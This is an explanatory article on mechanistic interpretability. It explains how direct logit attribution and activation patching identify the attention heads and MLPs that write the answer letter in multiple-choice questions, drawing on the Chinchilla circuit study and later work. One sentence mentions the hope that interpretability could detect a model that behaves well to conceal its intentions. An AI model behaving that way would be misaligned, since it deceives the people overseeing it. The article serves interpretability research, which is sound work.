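# Finding and Classifying the Attention Heads and MLPs That Write the Answer in Multiple-Choice Question Answering

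## What a multiple-choice answer requires of a transformer

Large language models are often tested with multiple-choice questions, which they answer by giving the letter of one of the listed options. Most of these models are transformers, networks with many layers that each contain a set of attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out what these components compute and how they combine to produce a model's behaviour. When a model answers a multiple-choice question, a small share of the heads and MLPs, called the output nodes, directly raises the score of the correct letter at the end of the computation. The central study of output nodes, *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), identified 45 of them in Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers learned in training).

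### One question, two jobs

This example is an easy question in the format of the Chinchilla study, but with a shorter opening line. The notes on the right are not part of the prompt.

```
Multiple-choice questions about astronomy.   prelude
Which planet orbits closest to the Sun?      question
(A) Venus                                    label A, option content "Venus"
(B) Mercury                                  label B, option content "Mercury"
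(C) Mars                                     label C, option content "Mars"
(D) Earth                                    label D, option content "Earth"
Answer: (                                    final position: the last bracket
```

The labels are the symbols A, B, C and D, and the option contents are the texts that follow them. The prompt ends with an opening bracket, so the natural continuation is a bare letter. The model predicts the answer from the computation at this bracket, which is the final position.

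To answer correctly, the model needs some knowledge of the planets to choose Mercury. It also has to connect that option's content with its label to produce "B", which doesn't depend on knowing astronomy. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (Robinson, Rytting and Wingate, 2022) named this second ability multiple choice symbol binding, or symbol binding for short. Most evaluations at the time avoided the need for it by showing the model the question without the list of options and comparing the probabilities it gave to each option's text as a continuation.

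Going from Mercury to B is trivial for a person, but language models can fail at it. Robinson and colleagues describe a question with the options pizza, lollipop and French beans. GPT-3 gave its highest probability to "A" when A was pizza, and still did when they reversed the order and A was French beans. To measure the problem, they put each question to a model in every possible order of its options (24 orders for four options) and recorded what proportion of the orders led to the model's most frequent answer. On 100 science questions, GPT-2 scored close to the minimum of 25%, Codex and the largest InstructGPT model were far more consistent, and GPT-3 fell in between. The measure ignores whether the answer is right, so a model that chose Mars in all 24 orders of the question above would score 100%.

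Questions can also test binding without testing knowledge. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) uses questions that contain their own answer. The prompt states that corn is yellow, asks what colour corn is, and lists four colours. All the models tested could supply the colour word every time when there was no list, but some did poorly when they had to reply with a letter. Since these models plainly had the answer, the format must have caused the errors.

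Some evidence suggests that the two jobs also happen at different places inside a model. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, trained simple classifiers on the internal vectors of a Llama and a Qwen model. Right after the last option, the classifiers could recover the winning option's position in the list. They could recover the letter to output only near the end of the prompt, in later layers. So a search that works backwards from the letter, as the search for output nodes does, reaches the step that names the label before the step that chooses the option.

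### Inside the network

A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. In the Chinchilla format, each label letter is its own token, separate from the brackets around it. The model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, which is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. Every head and MLP then adds its output to the stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the stream to a communication channel because it does no processing itself and reading from it is the only way for later components to receive what earlier ones have written. A component's output stays in the stream unless a later component cancels it.

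Attention heads move information from one position to another. Consider a single head working at the final position of the astronomy question. It multiplies the residual stream at that position by a learned matrix $W_Q$ to get a query vector $q$. At each position $j$ in the prompt it uses two further matrices, $W_K$ and $W_V$, to compute a key vector $k_j$ and a value vector $v_j$. It then compares the query with each key by a dot product and turns the results into attention weights $a_j$, which are positive and sum to one:

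$$a_j = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad h = W_O \sum_j a_j v_j$$

Here $d_h$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The softmax function raises $e$ to the power of each number and divides by the total, so a number much larger than the rest gets most of the weight. The head uses these weights to average the value vectors, and an output matrix $W_O$ converts the average into the vector $h$ that the head adds to the residual stream. If the query matches the key at label B much better than any other key, the head writes a transformed copy of the stream's contents at label B.

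Elhage and colleagues point out that an attention head's computation has two separable parts. The queries and keys form the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends, while the values and output matrix form the OV circuit, which determines what it writes once it attends there. Researchers can therefore study where a head attends and what it copies separately.

A causal mask, which the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) includes in its standard account of attention, blocks every head from attending to later tokens. In a multiple-choice prompt, each label comes before its own content, so the residual stream at label B can hold information about Venus but none about Mercury. The model can therefore link B to Mercury only at later positions. Heads at the final position can attend to the whole prompt. The embedding of the last bracket is the same for every question, so any information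 at that position about a particular question came through attention.

MLPs work on one position at a time. An MLP multiplies the stream by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each of the resulting numbers (its neurons), and multiplies by another matrix to get the vector it adds back:

$$m = W_{\text{out}}\, g(W_{\text{in}}\, x)$$

An MLP can therefore transform what the heads have brought to the final position, but it cannot fetch anything from elsewhere in the prompt.

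Chinchilla divides the vector in the stream by its root mean square (RMS), the square root of the average of its squared entries, before each head and MLP reads it and again before the model computes its prediction. It also multiplies each entry by a learned gain. Lieberum and colleagues fold these gains into the next matrix, so that only the division by the RMS remains. Some other transformers use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) show in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that one can treat LayerNorm the same way if one holds its scaling factor constant.

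### The logits as a sum

After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a prediction. The unembedding matrix $W_U$ has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and the dot product of a row with the normalised vector is that token's logit. Softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. If the logits of A, B, C and D are 5, 7, 4 and 4, then among these four tokens B gets a probability of about 81%, A about 11%, and C and D about 4% each. Adding 3 to all four logits would not change this split, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

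The final vector is just the starting embedding plus everything the components have added. Write $x_0$ for the embedding at the final position, $m_\ell$ for the output of the MLP in layer $\ell$, and $h_{\ell,i}$ for the output of head $i$ in that layer, all taken at the final position. Chinchilla has 80 layers with 64 heads each, so its logits are

$$\text{logits} = \frac{1}{\mathrm{RMS}}\, W_U \Big( x_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{80} m_\ell + \sum_{\ell=1}^{80} \sum_{i=1}^{64} h_{\ell,i} \Big)$$

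The method relies on this equation. With the RMS fixed, everything outside the bracket is a linear map, so it can be applied to each term in the bracket separately and the results added. The logit of B is therefore the sum of 5,201 contributions, one from each of 5,120 heads, one from each of 80 MLPs, and one from the embedding. A researcher can run the model once, save every component's output, multiply each output by the row of $W_U$ for B, and divide by the RMS to get that component's contribution.

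Lieberum and colleagues' version of the equation applies a softmax to the right-hand side, which gives probabilities, and leaves out the embedding. Neither difference matters much here. The additive split holds for the logits, before the softmax, and the embedding comes from the same bracket token in every prompt, so it cannot consistently favour the correct letter across questions.

Treating the RMS as fixed is an approximation, because the RMS depends on the whole vector and so on every component. If one head had written something else, the RMS would have changed a little and rescaled all the other contributions. Lieberum and colleagues found that this change was small when they altered a single component, because the last few layers account for most of the final RMS. They warn that the approximation may fail if one deletes components in those layers.

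A deeper limit is that the sum describes a single run. It gives the amount a head contributed to the logit of B. That amount alone does not determine what the logit would have been without the head, because later components read from the same residual stream and might have produced different outputs.

### Direct and total effect

An output node is an attention head or MLP layer whose output at the final position directly raises the logit of the correct label. A diagram with three nodes is enough to define "directly."

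```
head H ─────────────────► logit of B
   │                          ▲
   └───────► MLP M ───────────┘
```

Head H adds its output to the residual stream. Part of that output changes the logit of B without passing through any later component. This change is H's direct effect, which is the quantity the additive equation assigns to H. H's output also feeds into MLP M in a later layer and affects M's output, which changes the logit too. H's total effect is the whole change in the logit, including the change through M.

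For example, suppose H's output adds 2 to the logit of B and causes M to subtract 1.5. H has a direct effect of 2 but a total effect of only 0.5. A head can also have a large total effect without being an output node. It may write a vector orthogonal to the row for B, so that its direct effect is zero, while a later head uses that vector to find the right label.

To measure the total effect, we replace H's output with a different value, such as its output on another question, and recompute everything after it. To measure the direct effect by intervention, we change the value only on the arrow from H to the logit, while M still receives H's original output. This is easy in a transformer because the input to any component, before normalisation, is a sum, so we can subtract H's old output from it and add the new one.

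Lieberum and colleagues treat a direct effect on the logits as necessary but not sufficient for a component to belong at the end of the circuit, because its indirect effect could cancel or outweigh its direct effect. Ranking components by direct effect therefore gives a list of candidates, and finding out how much they matter requires interventions on the running model.

### From two-layer models to Chinchilla

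All of these tools existed before 2023, but nobody had shown that they would work on a model of Chinchilla's size. Elhage and colleagues had developed their account on transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) explained how a real language model, GPT-2 small, completes sentences that call for the name of an indirect object. Their circuit, the set of components that together carry out the task, had 26 attention heads in seven classes. But GPT-2 small has 117 million parameters, about one six-hundredth as many as Chinchilla.

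Besides size, Lieberum and colleagues saw a second weakness in this earlier work, which was that it focused on which components pass information to which, and less on what the information is. Knowing only the connections makes it hard to predict what a circuit will do with unfamiliar input, such as a question whose options are labelled O, E, B and P. The researchers hoped that detailed knowledge of a model's internal reasoning would eventually help people oversee it, and perhaps detect a model that behaves well in order to conceal its intentions.

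Multiple choice suited the purpose because naming the label is an algorithmic step, like those circuit analysis had handled before. The 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla could not do it, so the test required a larger model. The paper adds that the ability probably appears late because multiple-choice questions are rare in training data, rather than because the task is inherently hard for a network to learn.

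They studied only this algorithmic part, not how the model retrieves knowledge. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (May 2026) likewise describes the Chinchilla analysis as a study of how a choice the model already represents gets mapped onto the letter it must emit. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the Chinchilla paper, reported when he posted it to the Alignment Forum that nothing fundamental about the existing tools broke at the larger scale, though the infrastructure was painful to work with and finding the circuit by hand took many months.

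## Choosing the model, the questions and the prompt

Before looking for output nodes, a researcher has to check that the model can reliably match the correct answer to its letter. The additive equation splits the logits of any model on any prompt, even if the model is guessing. A model that cannot bind symbols will therefore still yield a ranking of heads and MLPs, but the top-ranked ones may just favour the letter A whatever the question.

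### Which models can bind symbols

Lieberum and colleagues tested three sizes of Chinchilla on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a benchmark of roughly 16,000 exam-style questions in 57 subjects, where guessing gives 25%. They put five solved examples before each question (5-shot) and scored the answers once by label and once by the text of the options.

| Model | Scored by label | Scored by text |
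|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla 1B | 25% | 27% |
| Chinchilla 7B | 26% | 32% |
| Chinchilla 70B | 68% | 65% |

The 7B model did no better than chance when answering with letters but seven points better than chance when answering with text, which suggests that it has learned some answers it cannot express as a letter. This is weak evidence, so the researchers also wrote questions that need no knowledge. In one, the model must choose which of "concent", "confir", "rout" and "cand" corresponds to "concent". Only the 70B model beat chance on these questions. The two smaller models limited their answers to A, B, C and D but did not favor the correct letter: their average loss (the negative log probability of the correct letter) was about 1.39, or $\ln 4$, which is what a model gets by giving each of the four letters a probability of 25%.

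Those results are from 2023, and much smaller models can now do this. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested four open models for *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, on an enlarged set of the colour questions described in the previous section, without solved examples. Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 2B answered every question correctly and Llama 3.1 8B answered 92%, though the test set had only 50 questions. GPT-2 small answered 6%. It could score below the 25% expected from guessing because an answer counted only if the model gave the right letter a higher probability than every other token in the vocabulary. When only the four labels were compared, GPT-2 small scored 30%.

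The same change shows up on MMLU. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), a study of how prompt formatting affects multiple-choice scores, Qwen 2.5 7B reaches 71% with no solved examples, slightly more than Chinchilla 70B had scored with five.

Training seems to matter more here than size. Wiegreffe and colleagues ran the colour questions on saved copies of Olmo 7B from different points in its training. Accuracy rose from near chance to near 100% between 80,000 and 100,000 steps, early in a run of about 652,000. The number of parameters stayed the same, so size cannot explain the jump.

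High accuracy does not guarantee a clear signal. At 100,000 training steps, Olmo ranked the correct letter first by only a small logit margin, and the margin kept growing with further training. A search for output nodes therefore has a weaker signal to measure in a model that has only just learned the format.

### Synthetic questions and real ones

The colour questions form a task called Copying Colors from Context, or Colors. Each question states its own answer so that the model needs no prior knowledge. The task has 105 test questions, each with three wrong options picked at random from the dataset's ten colours.

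In this design, most of the stated facts are true of the object, so a model could remember that bananas are yellow instead of reading it in the prompt. Wong and colleagues prevented this by replacing every object with "this object", as in "This object is white." The results in *MIB* suggest that the concern is justified, at least for Llama 3.1 8B. Its accuracy dropped from 92% to about 70% when the prompt stated an unusual colour, such as a pink banana. Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 0.5B still got at least 92%.

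Synthetic questions isolate symbol binding, but researchers also want to know how the model answers real questions. Lieberum and colleagues did their main analysis on MMLU. They kept only six topics on which Chinchilla did particularly well, because they assumed this would make the circuit easier to find. They also report, without showing the data, that largely the same components were responsible for the answers to the token-matching questions.

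Olmo's behaviour somewhat supports that assumption. Wiegreffe and colleagues saw smaller and more variable gaps between the letters' logits on datasets that were harder for Olmo, even on the questions it got right. The drawback of choosing easy topics is that the output nodes are identified on questions the model can mostly answer. The same components might behave differently when the model is uncertain, and Lieberum and colleagues limit their claims to the exact distribution of prompts they tested.

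### Twelve prompts for every question

A model can do well on one format and fail on a slightly different one. To find models without this weakness, Wiegreffe and colleagues turned every question into 12 prompts, putting the correct answer in each of the four positions with each of three sets of labels: A/B/C/D, Q/Z/R/X and 1/2/3/4.

For each label set, they averaged accuracy over the four places. A model that always answers A is right in only one of the four places, so it averages 25%. They then took the lowest of the three averages as the model's score, so doing well on A/B/C/D could not make up for failing on Q/Z/R/X. This score counts only correct answers, whereas the measure of Robinson and colleagues gives credit for any stable choice.

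They ran the screen on Colors, MMLU and HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most sensible continuation of a passage. They kept the best performer from each of three model families: Olmo 7B Instruct, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Averaged over the prompts, all three scored more than 20 points above chance on every dataset.

Unusual labels are hard for small models. In Mueller and colleagues' experiments, Qwen 2.5 0.5B answered every colour question correctly when the options were labelled A to D or 1 to 4, but only 52% with random letters such as E, Z, F and L. Gemma 2 2B's accuracy fell from 100% to 70%. A test that used only the standard labels would have missed this problem in both models. Chinchilla 70B answered poorly when the options were labelled with numbers, so the findings about its output nodes cover only lettered options.

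### Getting the answer into one token

Direct logit attribution uses a particular token's row of the unembedding matrix, so the researcher has to know which token the model will answer with. In Llama 3.1's vocabulary, "D" is token 35 and "D" with a space in front is token 423, each with its own row. If a model splits its probability between them, an analysis that uses only one row can miss a head that raises the other token's logit.

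Lieberum and colleagues ended their prompt with "Answer: (" because a looser ending let Chinchilla spread its prediction over several nearly identical tokens. The labels in the list also follow brackets, so the answer "B" is the same token as the label "B", and a head that copies the label's identity will raise the right logit. With a list like "B. Mercury" and a prompt that ends with "Answer:", the label is a bare "B" but the answer may be "B" with a leading space, so the head has to convert one into the other.

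*Mind the Gap* compares both ways of reading the answer in 15 models, and all of them score higher on MMLU when the space is part of the answer token, even though that token then differs from the label token. The gain is usually small (Llama 3.1 8B goes from 61.5% to 63.9%), but it exceeds 11 points for Qwen 2.5 72B on HellaSwag. The choice of token also changes which model comes first on MMLU. An answer token that matches the label token may therefore not be the one the model gives more probability, so it is safer to check the actual probabilities before choosing a row. Larger changes to the prompt can lower accuracy more. For example, listing the options before the question cut the Llama score from 63.9% to 48%.

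Llama 3.1 splits a space and a digit into two tokens, so a number label has the same answer token whether or not a space precedes it. Chinchilla's tokeniser turns a bracketed number into a single token, so to test number labels, the Chinchilla researchers had to replace the brackets with colons and reword the end of the prompt. They also had to add up the probabilities of several forms of each answer, including the number written as a word.

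Another choice is whether to include solved examples in the prompt. Lieberum and colleagues used five to measure accuracy but none (0-shot) when they analysed the components. One reason to leave them out, given by Mueller and colleagues, is that learning from examples in the prompt is a behaviour of its own and hard to separate from the task.

Wiegreffe and colleagues mostly used three examples in the prompt because models answered more consistently with them, especially models without instruction tuning (extra training to follow requests). For Olmo 7B Instruct, the examples barely changed accuracy but changed the logits a lot. The predicted letter got nearly all the probability with three examples, but not with none. The layers that mattered most also depended on the number of examples, so a list of output nodes found with 3-shot prompts may not apply to 0-shot prompts.

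### Choosing the second prompt

Checking a component by patching requires a second prompt, because the method replaces the component's output on one prompt with its output on another. If the component writes the same vector on both, the replacement changes nothing and the component looks irrelevant. What differs between the prompts therefore decides which components can show up. Here are three possible partners for the astronomy question from the previous section:

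| Prompt | Options | Answer | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (A) Venus (B) Mercury (C) Mars (D) Earth | B | |
| Moved content | (A) Venus (B) Mars (C) Mercury (D) Earth | C | Place and letter of the answer |
| Changed labels | (Q) Venus (Z) Mercury (R) Mars (X) Earth | Z | Letter of the answer |
| Different question: "Which planet is the largest?" | (A) Saturn (B) Neptune (C) Uranus (D) Jupiter | D | Question, content, place and letter |

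Mercury is still the right planet when the content is moved, so this pair can reveal components that carry the answer's place or letter, but not those that carry only the information "Mercury". We can't use it to distinguish place from letter, because the second option is always B and the third is always C.

Changing the labels keeps the answer in second place, so the experiment no longer detects a component that carries only "second option" but still detects one that carries the letter. In Olmo 7B Instruct, Wiegreffe and colleagues patched the whole residual stream at the final position and identified layer 24 when they moved the answer, but layer 29 when they replaced the letters with numbers. They suggest that layer 24 may encode the answer's place and layer 29 the label at that place. Moving the answer alone would have given no reason to separate the two.

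An experiment can also change the answer's place and letter independently. Mueller and colleagues supply nine alternative versions of each colour question, some of which combine two changes. Suppose the original answer is D, in fourth place, and the second prompt has the labels E, Z, F and L with the answer third, at F. If a component from the second run carries the answer's place, patching it into the first run should push the model towards C, the third label in the original prompt. If it carries the letter, patching should push the model towards F, which is not one of the original labels.

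Using a different question in the second prompt changes almost everything, so components that carry the content of the answer can also show up. Lieberum and colleagues did this for Chinchilla, pairing two MMLU prompts with different correct letters. The two prompts usually differ in length, so a head cannot pass the test by attending to a fixed token position. But the words of the two questions do not line up, so the researcher can swap outputs only at corresponding positions, such as the labels and the final bracket. Both prompts also use the labels A to D, so a component that raises the scores of all four letters equally will not show up, even though it helps the model answer with a letter. Lieberum and colleagues found several such components while exploring Chinchilla but left them out of the analysis.

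This choice can have a large effect, which varies between models. Wong and colleagues patched the residual stream at the line break after an option, matching options by their labels, and measured how much of the original answer's logit this restored. In Llama 3.2 3B, patching restored 94% when the second prompt had two labels swapped, but only 18% when it had two contents swapped. In Qwen3 8B, it restored 72% with swapped labels and 91% with swapped contents.

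Whatever the contrast, the two prompts need different correct answers, and the model has to get both right. Wiegreffe and colleagues required this of every pair. If the model gets the second prompt wrong, that run may contain no correct answer to transfer. This is a real risk with unusual labels. For example, Qwen 2.5 0.5B would fail the second prompt in about half of all pairs that used random letters.

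## Ranking components by their direct contribution to the answer logit

Direct logit attribution gives a first list of candidate output nodes without intervening on the model. It computes the terms of the additive equation for only the four labels, so one forward pass per prompt is enough to score all of Chinchilla's heads and MLPs.

### The calculation

Lieberum and colleagues score each component in five steps:

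1. Run the model on a prompt $p$. Store the output $f(p)$ of every head and MLP at the final position, along with the RMS of the final residual stream, $\mathrm{RMS}_p$.
2. Multiply each output by the unembedding rows for A, B, C and D, and divide by $\mathrm{RMS}_p$. This gives four numbers for each component.
3. Subtract the mean of the four numbers from each of them.
4. Read off the number for the correct label, which is the component's net effect on this prompt.
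5. Average the net effects over all prompts and sort the components.

Write $W_U^{ABCD}$ for the four rows and $y$ for the correct label. Steps 2 to 4 are then

$$\Delta(p) = \frac{1}{\mathrm{RMS}_p}\, W_U^{ABCD} f(p), \qquad \text{net effect}(p) = \Delta_y(p) - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k \in \{A,B,C,D\}} \Delta_k(p)$$

Suppose B is correct, and consider a head and an MLP that add these amounts to the logits:

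| Component | A | B | C | D | Mean | Net effect on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| MLP | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |

The MLP adds more to the logit of B than the head does, but it adds the same amount to the logits of the other three labels. It therefore doesn't help the model choose among the four, and step 3 removes its whole contribution.

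A head can also have a positive net effect without raising the logit of B. If it lowers the logits of A, C and D by 1 each and leaves B unchanged, the mean change is −0.75 and the net effect on B is 0.75. Some heads work by elimination in this way. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) applies direct logit attribution to a model that places digits in a grid. When a digit already appears in a column, one head lowers that digit's logit for every cell in the column.

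### Four labels or the whole vocabulary

Step 3 could instead subtract the mean over every token in the vocabulary. The four labels barely affect this mean because the vocabulary has many thousands of tokens. Suppose the mean is 0 for both the head and the MLP in the table. The head then scores 1.4 and the MLP scores 2.0, so the MLP ranks first.

Centring on the four labels shows which components make the model answer B instead of A, C or D, while centring on the whole vocabulary shows which make it answer B instead of any other token. The MLP helps with the second because it raises the logits of all four labels above those of words that would not be valid answers. Whole-vocabulary centring also gives a positive score to a component that lowers the logits of thousands of unrelated tokens and leaves the label logits unchanged.

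Lieberum and colleagues centred on the labels because they wanted to know how the model identifies the correct option, not how it knows that the question is multiple choice. They say a full investigation would need both versions.

Wiegreffe and colleagues plotted both the sum of the label logits that each head writes in Olmo 7B Instruct and the differences between them. In each layer, only one to four of the 32 heads wrote a noticeable amount to any label. These were mostly the same heads that separated one label from another, so the choice of centring matters little for Olmo's heads, but it matters more for the MLPs. The layer 29 MLP raised the logits of all the labels by a lot and hardly separated them, so it would rank high under one version and low under the other.

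### The fixed normalisation factor

Step 2 treats the RMS as fixed, although removing a component would change it slightly. To see how large the resulting error is, let $r$ be the final residual stream, $c$ the component's output, $\sigma$ the RMS of $r$, and $\sigma'$ the RMS of $r - c$. The true direct effect is the logit computed from $r$ minus the logit computed from $r - c$, each with its own RMS. With $w$ for the label's unembedding row, subtracting the attributed amount $w \cdot c / \sigma$ leaves

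$$\text{error} = \frac{w \cdot r}{\sigma} - \frac{w \cdot (r-c)}{\sigma'} - \frac{w \cdot c}{\sigma} = w \cdot (r - c)\left(\frac{1}{\sigma} - \frac{1}{\sigma'}\right)$$

The error is proportional to the logit that all the other components supply. Suppose they give B a logit of 20, and removing a head would lower the RMS by 1%. The error is then about −0.2. If the head's attribution is 0.1, its true direct effect is about −0.1, so the attribution has the wrong sign.

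Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this error for every attention head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 passages of ordinary text. The average gap between the attribution and the true direct effect was 49% of the average size of the true effect. They then replaced the variable scaling factor in LayerNorm with a constant and fine-tuned the model until it predicted text almost as well as before. The error was zero in this model but 58% in a control model fine-tuned the same way with ordinary LayerNorm, so the variable scaling caused the error.

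That 49% is for the raw logit of the next token. The error in a net effect is probably smaller, because the formula also holds for differences between labels. If the other components add 3 more to B's logit than to the average label's, the same 1% change in the RMS causes an error of only 0.03.

*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) also supports using relative measures. Oskin removed the components that contributed most to a prediction and compared the change in the predicted token's logit with the change in its margin over the strongest rival. Removing components shrinks the residual stream, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and inflates the logits. In GPT-2, this inflation moved the raw logit in the opposite direction from what the attribution predicted. The margin is much less sensitive to this inflation.

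A researcher can check any component for this error by subtracting its stored output from the stored residual stream and redoing only the final normalisation and unembedding, which takes little compute. A component is suspect if its score changes a lot or switches sign.

### One average for four letters

The average in step 5 can hide large differences between prompts with different correct letters. Here are the net effects of two invented components:

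| Component | A correct | B correct | C correct | D correct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Specialised | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 2.2 | 0.4 |

Two components can get the same rank even though one helps with every answer and the other helps only when the answer is D. Reporting a separate average for each of the four answer letters reveals the difference. Lieberum and colleagues found large differences between letters in Chinchilla, particularly among the MLPs. When Wiegreffe and colleagues split their results for whole layers by letter, the patterns in Olmo 7B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were similar for all four. Qwen 2.5 1.5B showed an early preference for A at layer 20, but this had mostly disappeared by layer 22.

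The mix of correct letters in the sample also affects the ranking. A component that ignores the question and always adds 2 to B and nothing to the other labels has a net effect of 1.5 when B is correct and −0.5 when B is wrong. If each letter is correct equally often, these average to zero, so a fixed preference for one letter cannot put a component on the list. But if B is correct in 40% of the prompts, the average is 0.3. A random sample of MMLU prompts will rarely have a perfectly even mix. Averaging within each letter first, and then over the four letters, removes the problem.

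### The 45 nodes in Chinchilla

Lieberum and colleagues averaged the net effects over 128 randomly chosen prompts. A few components had moderately large effects, followed by a long tail of small ones. The top 45 components, 32 attention heads and 13 MLPs, accounted for 80% of the summed positive direct effect. These are the output nodes they examine in the rest of the study. Head 62 in layer 40 (L40 H62) had the largest direct effect, although it is only halfway through the network.

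The list contains 0.9% of Chinchilla's 5,200 heads and MLPs. It includes 0.6% of the heads but 16% of the MLPs, perhaps partly because an MLP is a much bigger unit. Each layer's MLP counts as one node however many neurons it has, while the attention in the same layer counts as 64 nodes, one per head.

The 45 components are a convenient working set, chosen with a cut-off of 80%. Many other components make small contributions, so a cut-off of 70% would have given a shorter list and 90% a longer one. Harder questions might also need a longer list to reach 80%, because Oskin found that confident predictions depend on fewer components than uncertain ones, and the Chinchilla prompts came from six topics on which the model did particularly well.

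Some of Chinchilla's components have a consistently negative net effect, meaning they lower the correct label's logit relative to the others. Lieberum and colleagues left these out of the total when they calculated the 80%, probably to avoid shares above 100%, which are awkward to interpret. For example, if the positive components add 10 logits and the negative ones take away 4, the net total is 6. A group that adds 8 then supplies 80% of the positive total but 133% of the net total.

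The disadvantage is that the 80% doesn't measure how much the negative components subtract. The output nodes could supply 80% of the positive total whether the negative components cancel almost none of that total or most of it.

Oskin tested how much the choice of total matters in a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small. The test used a much finer division than whole heads and MLPs: 46,080 components, each a single MLP neuron or a single channel of an attention head. For each of 115 predictions, Oskin ranked the components by their contribution and counted how many it took to reach 90% of the total, with the total defined in three ways:

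| Total | Components needed for 90% (median) |
|---|---|
| Positive contributions minus negative ones | 53 |
| Positive contributions only | 11,974 |
| All contributions, ignoring their sign | 23,971 |

In this model, the negative contributions were typically twenty times as large as the net total. The ratio is probably lower for whole heads, because opposing channels within a head cancel before they are counted, so these figures do not carry over to Chinchilla. But they show that a count of important components means little unless the total is reported with it. The count of 45 nodes in Chinchilla is of the middle type in the table, with a lower cut-off and larger units.

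It is less clear whether negative contributions do anything useful. Oskin looked for components that suppress a particular rival token and found none, since the components that lowered a rival token's logit also lowered the logits of other tokens. The heads in the digit-placing model do suppress specific candidates, but that model's task has explicit rules for excluding them.

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) ranks heads by how much more they write towards the answer from the passage that contains it than from the rest of the text. The method keeps negative scores instead of setting them to zero, because they identify heads that support the answer mainly from the rest of the text.

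### Contributions that later heads erase

Direct attribution assumes that whatever a component writes stays in the residual stream until the end. But a transformer has many more neurons and head outputs than its residual stream has dimensions, so Elhage and colleagues had already suggested that some components might do memory management, clearing earlier outputs to make room.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case of later heads removing an earlier head's output in a four-layer transformer. They measured how much of an output $b$ remained in a later residual stream $a$ with the ratio $a \cdot b / \lVert b \rVert^2$, which is 1 when the output is fully present and 0 when it is gone. For head 2 in layer 0, the ratio stayed near 1 through the next layer, then dropped to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2. Six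 of the eight heads in layer 2 wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 90% of the early head's output.

To test whether the six later heads were responding to the early head or just happened to oppose it, the researchers subtracted the early head's output from the input to their value computation. The ratio then stayed at 0.91, so most of the erasure depended on the later heads reading the early head's output.

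Direct logit attribution is misleading about this exchange. It assigns the early head a large contribution and the erasing heads a large one of the opposite sign, although most of the early head's output never reaches the end of the model. Across a sample of ordinary text, the two contributions had a correlation of −0.70. For every logit attributed to the early head, about −0.6 logits were attributed to the erasing heads.

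Janiak and colleagues then wrote four prompts for which the early head seemed to support the right answer. One began "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", and the model correctly predicted "bottom". According to the attribution, the early head favoured "bottom" over "top". But its attributed contribution hardly changed when the researchers replaced its input with unrelated text. The head was writing much the same vector whatever the prompt, and that vector happened to point towards "bottom". The contributions of other high-scoring heads on the same prompts changed greatly under the replacement, as expected of heads that use the prompt.

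In multiple-choice questions, an even mix of correct letters protects against this error, because a constant vector has an average net effect of zero. Janiak and colleagues also recommend averaging over prompts with different correct answers. Averaging does not help when one head writes the correct letter each time and a later head erases its output. Suppose the first head has a net effect of 1.0 and the later head has a net effect of −0.9. Together they add only 0.1, but the ranking still shows the first head at 1.0. The 80% figure leaves out negative components such as the later head, so a reader who sees only the list of output nodes would not find it.

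Plotting the contributions of strongly positive components against those of later negative ones, prompt by prompt, can reveal such pairs. A tight negative correlation suggests that one head is responding to the other, but showing this requires an intervention like the subtraction above. Direct contributions are most suspect for early components. In Oskin's model, a vector written before the second layer kept about a tenth of its direction by the end of the network, whereas one written in the last third kept up to eight tenths.

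Lieberum and colleagues recognised that their list could contain false positives for this reason and considered filtering it by total effect. Interventions can give quite different numbers from attribution. When Oskin removed the highest-ranked components, the predicted token's logit fell by only 42% to 50% of the sum of their contributions, because the remaining components then computed something different.

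### Reading whole layers with the logit lens

A closely related technique, the logit lens, applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix to the whole residual stream partway through the network. If $x_\ell$ is the stream at the final position after layer $\ell$, the reading is

$$\text{lens}_\ell = \frac{1}{\mathrm{RMS}(x_\ell)}\, W_U\, x_\ell$$

The logit lens shows what the model would predict if it stopped after layer $\ell$. Since $x_\ell$ is the sum of everything written so far, the reading is a running total of the direct contributions, except that the lens usually divides by the RMS at layer $\ell$, while attribution divides by the RMS at the end of the model. If both used the same divisor, the change in the reading from one layer to the next would equal the summed contributions of the heads and the MLP in between.

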